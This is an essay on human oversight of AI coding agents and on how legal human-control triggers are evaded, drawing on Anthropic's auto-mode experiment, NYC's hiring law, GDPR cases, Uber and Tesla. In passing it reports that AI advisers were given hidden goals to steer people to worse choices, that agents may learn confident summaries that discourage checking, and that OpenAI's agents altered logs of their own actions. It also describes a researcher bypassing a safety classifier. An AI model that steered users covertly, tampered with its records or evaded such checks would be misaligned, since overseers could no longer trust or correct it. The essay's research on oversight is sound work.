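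Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited and paid. They worked in a coding environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic also checked whether the classifier would have blocked the same commands.

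The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier alone blocked 800, and the testers alone blocked 6.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either check could stop a command, adding a human to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At their overall rate, they would have caught about 16. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier, which makes the human check less useful.

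The result would be much worse if users could overrule the classifier. If it only warned them about the 937 commands, and they answered as the testers did, they would approve 800 and block 137. A warning would probably make people read more carefully, so they would probably approve fewer than 800. Still, some decisions may be safer if the user cannot reverse them with a click. In auto mode, the classifier is designed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

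In this test, having an approver was therefore only slightly better than having no check at all. A trigger that exempted agents whose users approve each action would have exempted the arrangement that let 910 dangerous commands through, but imposed duties on the one that let 116 through, because no human approved its actions.

### Approval fatigue

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which people who receive many similar requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard this as a core vulnerability. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit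 it by tiring reviewers or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have already had a habit of clicking "approve", or not understood the commands. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall in the detection rate from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

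Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time. Mitchell and Ghosh had argued a year earlier that developers should always keep some human control over agents. All three now warn that overseeing an agent can weaken the skills that oversight requires. They trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*. Bainbridge observed that the more an automated system does, the less practice its human operator gets and the less the operator knows about what is happening. The operator is then least prepared when the system fails and someone has to take over.

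An agent's user is in a similar position, trying to finish a task while judging whether each step in a fast stream of plans, commands and results is safe. A programmer who stops writing code may gradually lose the ability to notice when an agent's code is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make this worse. If developers train agents to win users' approval, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage careful checking.

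One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but their evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for short-term fatigue. The evidence for skill loss comes partly from users' own accounts and partly from studies of other tasks, such as writing essays with AI.

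If a reviewer's attention is limited, asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two imaginary systems. One asks its reviewer about five actions, and the reviewer reads each request. The other asks about hundreds of routine actions, and by the three-hundredth the reviewer is approving requests without reading them, so a malicious action gets through.

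Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session and one of the later ones is dangerous. A user who has to approve all 200 has about a 5% chance of stopping it. If software instead picks out the ten most suspicious actions, these include the dangerous one 89% of the time. A user who sees only those ten is still fairly fresh and has a 17% chance of stopping the dangerous action if it is among them, so the overall chance is 0.89 × 0.17 = 15%. Asking for approval a twentieth as often triples the chance of stopping the action, although letting the software block it would be safer still.

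### Prompts and harm in ordinary use

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show whether they review carefully, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do not simply accept everything they see. Many users change their settings so that fewer prompts appear.

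Anthropic then compared the harm with and without manual approval. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a temporary file would score 0 for harm, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

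In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent did something that scored at least 7 for severity and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The manual sessions had the higher rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

This comparison is weaker than the experiment because Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random. Auto mode was still optional, so people doing risky work may have kept manual approval out of caution. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. If many users already did this, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if the approvals prevented some of it.

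Looking only at flagged sessions could also distort the result. Suppose, hypothetically, that people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode and that 20 in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged those 20 along with 297 harmless manual sessions and 813 harmless automatic ones, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% (20 in 317) for manual mode and 2.4% (20 in 833) for automatic mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. The production data therefore fit the experiment's result but add little to it.

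### Experts who follow the agent

A permission prompt takes a second to answer, and the person answering may not know much about the command. Professionals who have about an hour and a question in their own speciality should do better. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 2026) describes a randomised trial with 50 such professionals, all analysts who specialised in causal inference (working out from data whether one thing causes another). Each used Claude Code to assess an advisory service for the members of an invented farming cooperative, then recommended whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4%, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

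The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces them:

- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs
- compare farms' levels of output, or how their output changed over time
- assess the service for all members, or only for enrolled farms
- give every farm equal weight, or give more weight to farms that produce more

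For each of these choices, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its option, falsify nothing, and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have done so about half the time. On average, analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if their agent favoured it than if their agent favoured the opposite one. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. That was 53 percentage points more often than when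 the agent agreed.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent may have influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices. Its four assigned preferences were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs confirmation.

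When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A signed statement that a reviewer had exercised independent judgment would therefore be poor evidence of control, even if the reviewer sincerely believed it.

The analysts would also have met most of the conditions that California's privacy regulations set for human involvement. They knew how to interpret the agent's output, had the data, and could choose the other option. But the regulations also require a reviewer to analyse the relevant information, and for 39% of the choices the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. An inspector who checked only their qualifications and job descriptions would have missed this.

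KIberblick lists the limits the paper acknowledges. The agent had instructions to take a side, and the study used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the method but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The instruction to take a side may matter less than it seems, because an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ordinary agents therefore have preferences too, although they may argue for them less.

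Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. 凤凰网 reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. But the analysts contributed little independent judgment, which is worrying because a reviewer who behaved like them would usually accept an option that an agent favoured for a harmful reason.

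Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and 14 colleagues with 233 people. They gave some AI advisers a hidden goal of steering people towards a worse option in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight times, and more than three-quarters of the people they misled still called them helpful. The participants were not professionals checking an agent's work, so the result may not carry over to a hospital or a bank.

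Expertise seems to help more with errors than with matters of judgment. In the analysts' trial, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals using an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but finished less of the test. An expert can recognise an invalid solution, but there is no error to find when the agent offers one of two valid choices. The study is too small to be conclusive.

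### Reasons to doubt the results

Anthropic ran or paid for the tests of auto mode, and it benefits if users see fewer approval prompts. It reports that team and enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). An agent that doesn't stop for approval can also run for hours, which makes the company's newest models more useful. These incentives could have influenced which tests the company chose to run and publish, though they don't make the figures wrong. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he asks for more independent confirmation of the security claims.

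The testers also had little at stake, because the code was not theirs and approving a bad command could not harm anything they cared about. An engineer responsible for an employer's database would probably be more careful. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes experimental research on oversight more broadly for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks. Real users may well do better than 13.6%, but to match the classifier they would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did.

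The headline figures also leave out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, found that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of its sessions. The classifier therefore lets most work proceed, but the 10% figure does not measure how many of the blocks were justified.

The classifier is also not reliable enough to be the only protection. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. When Apollo Research tested it with artificial attacks, it missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models in auto mode failed. These attempts used malicious instructions hidden in outside content. But in late August 2026, an outside security researcher got past the classifier in a small test, described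 in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026). A classifier that stops a fixed set of attacks may still fail against a new attack designed to beat it. wunderwuzzi recommends running agents in isolated environments and monitoring them, whether or not auto mode is on.

A classifier's mistakes can also spread further than a person's. A careless reviewer endangers the systems they oversee, whereas an attack that gets past a widely used classifier might work against many of its users. The evidence supports using a classifier instead of a tired person for routine commands, but not leaving a classifier in sole charge of an action that could cause a catastrophe.

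### Reviewing plans and setting limits

People can control an agent without approving every step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong. A person over the loop sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance. A company could make an agent wait for approval before every action in a long task, though few would want to, so the book slightly overstates the problem when it calls this impossible. A person who monitors the agent instead needs a way to tell harmful actions from merely unusual ones.

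The best evidence for plan review is that users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. A plan comes at a natural pause and gives users enough context to judge it. Suppose the hospital's maintenance agent proposed to delete 400 old files overnight. An engineer who had to approve each deletion would probably stop reading long before the last one. If the agent instead presented the whole plan, grouped by folder, the engineer might notice within a minute that one folder held patients' records.

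But users may reject plans mainly because they want a different design or a cheaper method, not because they have noticed a danger. Anthropic's experiment hid dangerous commands in permission prompts, not in plans, so it does not show how many dangerous plans people would catch. A plan also describes only what the agent intends to do, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions. To hold the agent to its plan, software would have to compare each action with the approved plan and stop anything outside it. Where that is impractical, Mitchell and colleagues suggest reviewing work in batches, so that a person can judge related changes together before they take effect.

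The Singapore Consensus describes Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve their agents' actions automatically more often, but also interrupt the agents more often. This suggests that they are not simply losing interest. They may be moving from checking each step to watching for trouble, which would be a reasonable way to use limited attention. However, more frequent interruptions do not prove that people interrupt at the right moments.

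Limits set in advance are a stronger defence of human control, because they work even when nobody is watching. Mitchell and colleagues use the term bounded autonomy for specifying what an agent may and may not do without approval. A person makes the decision once, with time to think, and software enforces it on every later action. The hospital group could give its agent an account that can archive files but not delete them, so the engineer would no longer need to spot a bad deletion at two in the morning. For security reasons, Willison similarly wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

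People still have to choose such limits well and keep them in place. Anthropic thought its test machines had no internet access, but a set-up mistake made that limit worthless. Strict limits also make an agent less useful, so the company will still need human judgment for important actions it does not want to ban. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to improve that judgment. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which might have helped the analysts in Anthropic's trial. Companies could also rotate reviewers before they tire, and avoid giving the job to anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved.

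A company can measure whether its reviewers provide effective control by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many they catch. That catch rate would be a better basis for a human-control trigger than the presence of an approver. Suppose a law exempted an agent only if its reviewers could catch at least 90% of dangerous actions. Reviewers who caught exactly 90% would find all 30 of 30 planted errors only about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04), so a perfect score on 30 realistic errors would be good evidence that a company's reviewers met the standard. Reviewers who performed like Anthropic's testers would find about four of the 30.

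Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff. Reviewers may also learn to score well without reviewing better. A law could reduce the first problem by requiring a team's combined results instead of individual scores. Someone outside the team could reduce the second by choosing the errors and changing them often.

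## How human-control triggers are evaded

Companies can evade a human-control trigger cheaply. If safety duties apply because nobody approves an agent's actions, the deployer can end those duties by naming an approver, even one who never blocks anything. Suppose, hypothetically, that an unsupervised agent needs an outside audit costing $200,000 a year, and that an employee paid $60 an hour could click through its requests in ten minutes each working day. The approvals would cost about $2,500 a year. The agent would keep all its abilities and most of its speed, whereas a company that trains a weaker model to stay below a capability threshold has a worse product to sell.

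No law yet applies a general human-control trigger to AI agents, so there is no direct evidence of evasion. The best evidence available is how employers, lenders, ride-hailing companies and carmakers have responded to similar rules over the years.

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) took effect in July 2023. It covers software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants, if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. An independent auditor must check the tool each year for bias by sex and race, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

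An earlier proposal would have covered most hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, but the final law applies only where the tool plays a large enough part in the decision. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists three ways in which a tool can do so:

- the employer relies on the tool's output alone
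- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment

The second condition produces odd results, because it can cover one employer and exempt another that gives the same software's score about twice the weight. If an employer gives the score a weight of 24% and four other criteria 19% each, the score is the heaviest criterion, so the law applies. If another employer gives the score 49% and an interview 51%, the law does not apply, as long as the employer never uses the score to overrule another conclusion.

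The rule blocks the simplest way to evade it, which is to have a person make the final hiring decision. An employer that uses a tool only to screen CVs still needs an audit. But the employer decides how much weight to give the tool's score, and outsiders can rarely check this.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study involving researchers from Cornell University and the institute Data & Society, 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city.

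These low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law. An employer that published nothing might have no hiring software, might have judged its software to be outside the law, might have emailed its notices to applicants, or might be in violation. From outside, the researchers could not distinguish these cases, so they could count employers that complied but not those that didn't. They named this problem null compliance.

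Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which suggests that many had classified themselves as exempt. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Others assured applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt an employer. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell students, so the pattern may differ for other kinds of work.

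Employers also had a reason to keep an audit private. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a tool looks suspect if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below 80%. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools, possibly most, would fail this test, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. An employer in that position has two reasons to claim that its recruiters make the real decisions.

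New York State's comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer they were accusing. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state found at least 17 potential problems in the same group.

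All 32 companies had published audits, so the comparison leaves out employers that had decided the law did not cover them. The city accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to look for violations beyond the complaints it receives. Timko and Schmidt report that the city cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is little reassurance, because a missing audit does not show whether an employer broke the law or was not covered by it, so the law will produce little evidence of non-compliance.

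Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department that has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as well as more money and staff, and that has shown an early interest in algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

The law did change some behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law, and one employer told the Cornell team that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. A human-control trigger can therefore push cautious companies towards more human judgment, but careless companies, which a safety law most needs to reach, are more likely to change only how they describe their decisions.

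### Courts that looked past the human role

Europe's privacy law has a similar weakness, since Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The German credit agency SCHUFA relied on this limit after a lender refused someone a loan. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached their credit score, but it gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision.

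If that argument had succeeded, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender made the decision without knowing how the score worked, and the agency, which did know, had not made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument in December 2023, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

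This approach is harder to evade than New York's because it depends on what happens to applicants, not on the weights a company writes down. An inspector could count how often the outcome followed the score in 1,000 loan files, but it is hard to decide what rate is too high. In Anthropic's trial, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, and a court could reasonably decide either way whether they drew strongly on its advice.

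The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a more obvious case of nominal control in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. The company said a team in Kraków reviewed such cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found the reviewers' role little more than symbolic, treated the dismissals as automated decisions, and ordered Uber to explain them. In related rulings on Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, it also found automated decisions in tasks such as assigning rides and scoring drivers for likely fraud.

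A company that relies on a symbolic reviewer therefore risks losing in court. But the drivers had to sue, with the help of a union and a campaign group, and the appeal ruling came two years after the first judgment. Uber also held most of the evidence about what the reviewers did. A court can still give an unfairly dismissed driver a remedy years later, but after a catastrophe a correct ruling would mainly help deter other companies.

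### Safety drivers and driver assistance

In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the testing permit that California requires. The state's rules covered cars that could drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring them. Uber argued that the rules did not apply because its cars needed a safety driver to monitor them. Twenty other companies had obtained permits for similar tests. Within a week the state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved its tests to Arizona. It obtained a California permit the following year.

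Uber's reading would have left the permit system with almost nothing to cover, because test cars routinely had safety drivers. The literal wording gave it some support, since a car that needs monitoring is not driving unmonitored. California's later testing rules ruled out this reading by stating that a manufacturer's employee monitoring from inside the car does not affect whether it counts as an autonomous test vehicle.

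In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose presence was supposed to take Uber's cars outside the permit rules, had been looking at a phone and was not in effective control of the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its safety drivers among the contributing factors. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, after Uber had sold its self-driving business, and received three years' probation.

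The dispute over Tesla is less one-sided. Its "Full Self-Driving" system steers, brakes and turns through city streets, but the customer must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla has told California that the system is therefore driver assistance, which the state's rules on autonomous testing exclude. As a result, the company needs no testing permit for its customers' cars and does not file the reports that permit holders must file. Critics reply that customers are in effect testing a self-driving system without a professional safety driver's training.

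In January 2022, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told Tesla that it was reconsidering the classification, but the formal case that followed was about advertising. In December 2025, the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had misled buyers about what its systems could do. In February 2026, it dropped a threatened suspension of Tesla's dealer licence after the company changed its wording. Tesla now sells the system as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The case settled what Tesla may call the product but left open whether having a customer in the driver's seat should keep it outside the testing rules.

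Tesla's classification is defensible because driver assistance is a real category, and a rule that treated every car with automatic steering as autonomous would cover far too many cars. But the classification assumes an attentive driver. In 2024, the federal road safety regulator closed an investigation into Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. In August 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 death, even though the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone.

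### Controls that users loosen later

Uber and Tesla each disputed how to classify a human role that existed from the start. With AI agents, the human role may also disappear after it has been assessed, because users can change the settings.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule pre-approving shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system), according to figures Anthropic published before it made automatic checking the default. Some of these rules are harmless, such as one that lets the agent list the files in a folder. But 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic regards the two as essentially equivalent, since an agent that can run any Python program can use one to delete files or send data.

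Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. The 62% includes people who did so only once, so it overstates how many habitually worked without checks, and the session figure better reflects daily practice.

The share of users with pre-approval rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. If an inspector had certified Claude Code in June as a tool whose users approve its commands, and the trend had continued, roughly another quarter of users would have had such rules by December. A yearly inspection would be too slow to track that change.

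These users wanted fewer interruptions. Hardly any were evading a law, because no law made their duties depend on the prompts. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted automatic checking partly because tiredness with prompts was pushing its engineers to switch off the checks entirely. A human-control trigger would give a company a reason to have approval steps in place during an assessment, but its engineers would still want to remove them afterward. The steps could then disappear even if the company had never planned to deceive anyone.

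Even an honest inspector could misjudge how much the agent could do at a given time by looking only at its saved rules. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that users can change the mode of a running session at any time, with a keyboard shortcut in the command-line version. When automatic checking is on, Claude Code sets aside the broadest pre-approval rules without deleting them, and they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. The inspector would need a record of which mode each session used and when it changed.

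### When another AI does the approving

In automatic mode, the approver is another AI model, which "reviews actions instead of you", according to Anthropic's documentation. By late October 2026, Anthropic was also making this mode the default for individual and team subscribers in most of its other Claude apps.

A law could treat this arrangement in two ways, and both have problems. If only people count as approvers, a company that replaces an inattentive reviewer with the classifier takes on new duties, even though the classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. If software also counts, any company can satisfy the law by connecting a second model, however poor, and calling it supervision. The second model may also share the first one's blind spots, especially if the same company trained both.

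Sometimes a company may not know that an AI is doing the approving. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading users' prompts and grading the answers, and that several lost their jobs for using AI to do this work, though they had been hired specifically for their human judgment. An employee who has to approve an agent's requests all day has the same temptation. If the employee used a chatbot to read each request and suggest an answer, the company's records would still list every approval as human.

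Safety depends on how many harmful actions the check stops, and how many the person responsible could still stop if the check failed, so a trigger should not depend on who or what clicks "approve". A law could accept a classifier as the check and still require a person with the power to shut the agent down if the classifier fails.

### Could one inattentive approver defeat the statute?

California and New York use the phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in part of their definitions of catastrophic risk. Suppose a security contractor uses an agent built on a frontier model to test a power company's network, and the agent attacks the wrong company, causing $1.5 billion of damage. An employee had approved all 300 of the agent's commands, spending an average of two seconds on each. If those approvals count as meaningful oversight, the incident falls outside this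 part of the definition.

The developer's lawyers could make a reasonable case that the employee's involvement counts as human oversight. The employee was a qualified engineer, saw every command and had the authority to refuse. Legislators had earlier considered the phrase "limited human oversight" and chose narrower words, which suggests that they didn't mean the law to cover cases where oversight was present but poor. California's privacy regulations list what a reviewer must know and do, so the state's rule-makers can write such conditions when they want them. Courts also tend to read laws with penalties narrowly.

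The opposing argument begins with the word "meaningful". If any approver were enough, legislators could have written "no human oversight". Nobody can work out in two seconds whether a command is aimed at the right network, so the employee's authority to refuse was of no practical use. The Amsterdam court reasoned similarly about Uber's reviewers, though its decision is not binding in California. The narrow reading would also let a company avoid the definition by paying someone to click, and courts usually try to avoid readings that make a safety law so easy to evade.

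The second reading is better, but it fails if a court infers from the damage that the oversight was not meaningful. Every successful attack would then qualify, even one that a careful reviewer missed, and the word "meaningful" would again have no effect. The court would have to assess what the reviewer was able to do before the attack, based on what the screen showed, how long there was to read it, and how often similar reviewers catch similar commands.

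The dispute doesn't affect other parts of the definition, such as expert help with a biological weapon, which apply no matter how many people approved the model's actions. Having one approver also wouldn't remove a developer's duty to plan. A large developer must assess foreseeable risks across all uses of its model, and after Anthropic's experiment it would be hard to argue that inattentive approval is unforeseeable.

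The phrase could do the most harm in incident reporting. Before a developer reports a critical safety incident to California, it must decide whether one has occurred. It may know little about the customer's employee, and it has an incentive to choose an interpretation that requires no report. New York's employers were in the same position when they decided how much weight their hiring software carried. If a developer decides that an incident doesn't qualify, the regulator might never learn of it, and a court might never consider the question. The legislature could prevent much of this by defining "meaningful", or by requiring a report whenever the damage is large enough, regardless of who approved the commands.

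### Testing the reviewer

A definition of meaningful oversight could start with the reviewer's knowledge, authority and time, much as California's privacy regulations do. McClune complains that the EU's AI Act calls for a competent, trained and authorised person but that nobody specifies how to provide one. Knowledge is the easiest of the three to check, with an exam or a qualification. Authority is harder, because a reviewer may have the right to refuse and still expect trouble for using it. An inspector could ask for examples of refusals and find out what happened to the reviewers who made them.

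Review time is easy to measure, but a minimum of 30 seconds for each of 200 approvals would take the reviewer at least 100 minutes, which for many tasks would cancel most of the time the agent saves. Reviewers could also wait 30 seconds and click without reading, so a minimum is useful mainly for ruling out the worst cases, such as approving each command after two seconds. It would also push companies to ask for fewer approvals, which would probably improve the ones that remain.

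Planted errors, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, test whether people catch problems rather than whether they have the training and authority to do so. Airports have long done something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. In undercover tests in 2015, American inspectors got banned items past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although every checkpoint had trained staff with full authority to stop them.

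The main difficulty is the number of tests required. To estimate a team's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points, an inspector needs up to 96 planted errors (1.96 × √(0.25/96) ≈ 0.10). With 30, the margin is about 18 points. A team that handles 1,000 requests a day, with one planted error in every 500, would need 48 working days to reach 96. Planting errors more often would be quicker, but people find common targets more reliably than rare ones, so the test would overstate the team's usual catch rate. The planted errors must also resemble the failures that matter, because a team that catches every obvious deletion may miss a slow leak of data.

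### Keeping records and locking the settings

Logs are the easiest protection against human control being loosened later. A useful log records what the reviewer saw, how long the request was open, what they decided, and every change of permission mode. An inspector could find the 300 approvals made in ten minutes, or the quarter of sessions that began with checks off, without interviewing anyone. The company has to keep these logs where the agent cannot alter them, since OpenAI's agents made small changes to the record of their own actions. It also has to protect them, because a full history of commands may contain passwords and customers' data.

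A company can go further and stop users from loosening the controls. In Claude Code, administrators can fix a default mode for the whole organisation or turn automatic mode off, and rules that forbid an action apply in every mode. They can also require the agent to always ask before using particular tools. A regulator could exempt an agent only if its owner had locked such settings and agreed to report any change. This would slow some engineers down, and a few would look for tools their employer doesn't control.

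### Removing the reward for a nominal reviewer

All of these remedies try to distinguish real human control from nominal control. Another approach is to impose the duties regardless of how much control humans have. *Null Compliance* recommends that New York define covered tools by their purpose, so that any system that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, whatever the employer said about its use. Employers would then gain nothing by understating the score's weight, and applicants would have the same protection with every employer that used the same software.

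A rule that applied regardless of how much control people had over the decision would cover too many employers. A small firm whose manager glances at a score and ignores it would owe the same audit as one that rejects people automatically. The rule would also remove the incentive to give people a larger role, which the original law was partly meant to create. Human control would no longer be the trigger but one of the duties, as in the AI Act's high-risk category.

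The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), made up of Britain's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, has taken a related position on AI agents. Its joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act on behalf of individual users. The regulators hold that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the business that deploys it. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what the four regulators expect from firms that launch such agents.

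That position discourages reclassification in both directions. A business is responsible whether or not a person was in charge, so it cannot escape blame by saying that the agent acted alone, and it has less to gain from pretending that a person was in charge. It should then want whatever control actually prevents harm, since it will have to pay for any harm that still occurs.

The statement covers less than a safety law for frontier models would need to. It interprets existing duties, mostly to consumers and the people whose data a firm holds, and creates no new ones for catastrophic risk. Holding a firm responsible after the event also does little to deter it if it could never pay for the damage. Britain's data protection rules on automated decisions still depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved, so a lender that would remain responsible for its agent's mistakes could try to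 avoid those rules by having an employee approve every refusal.
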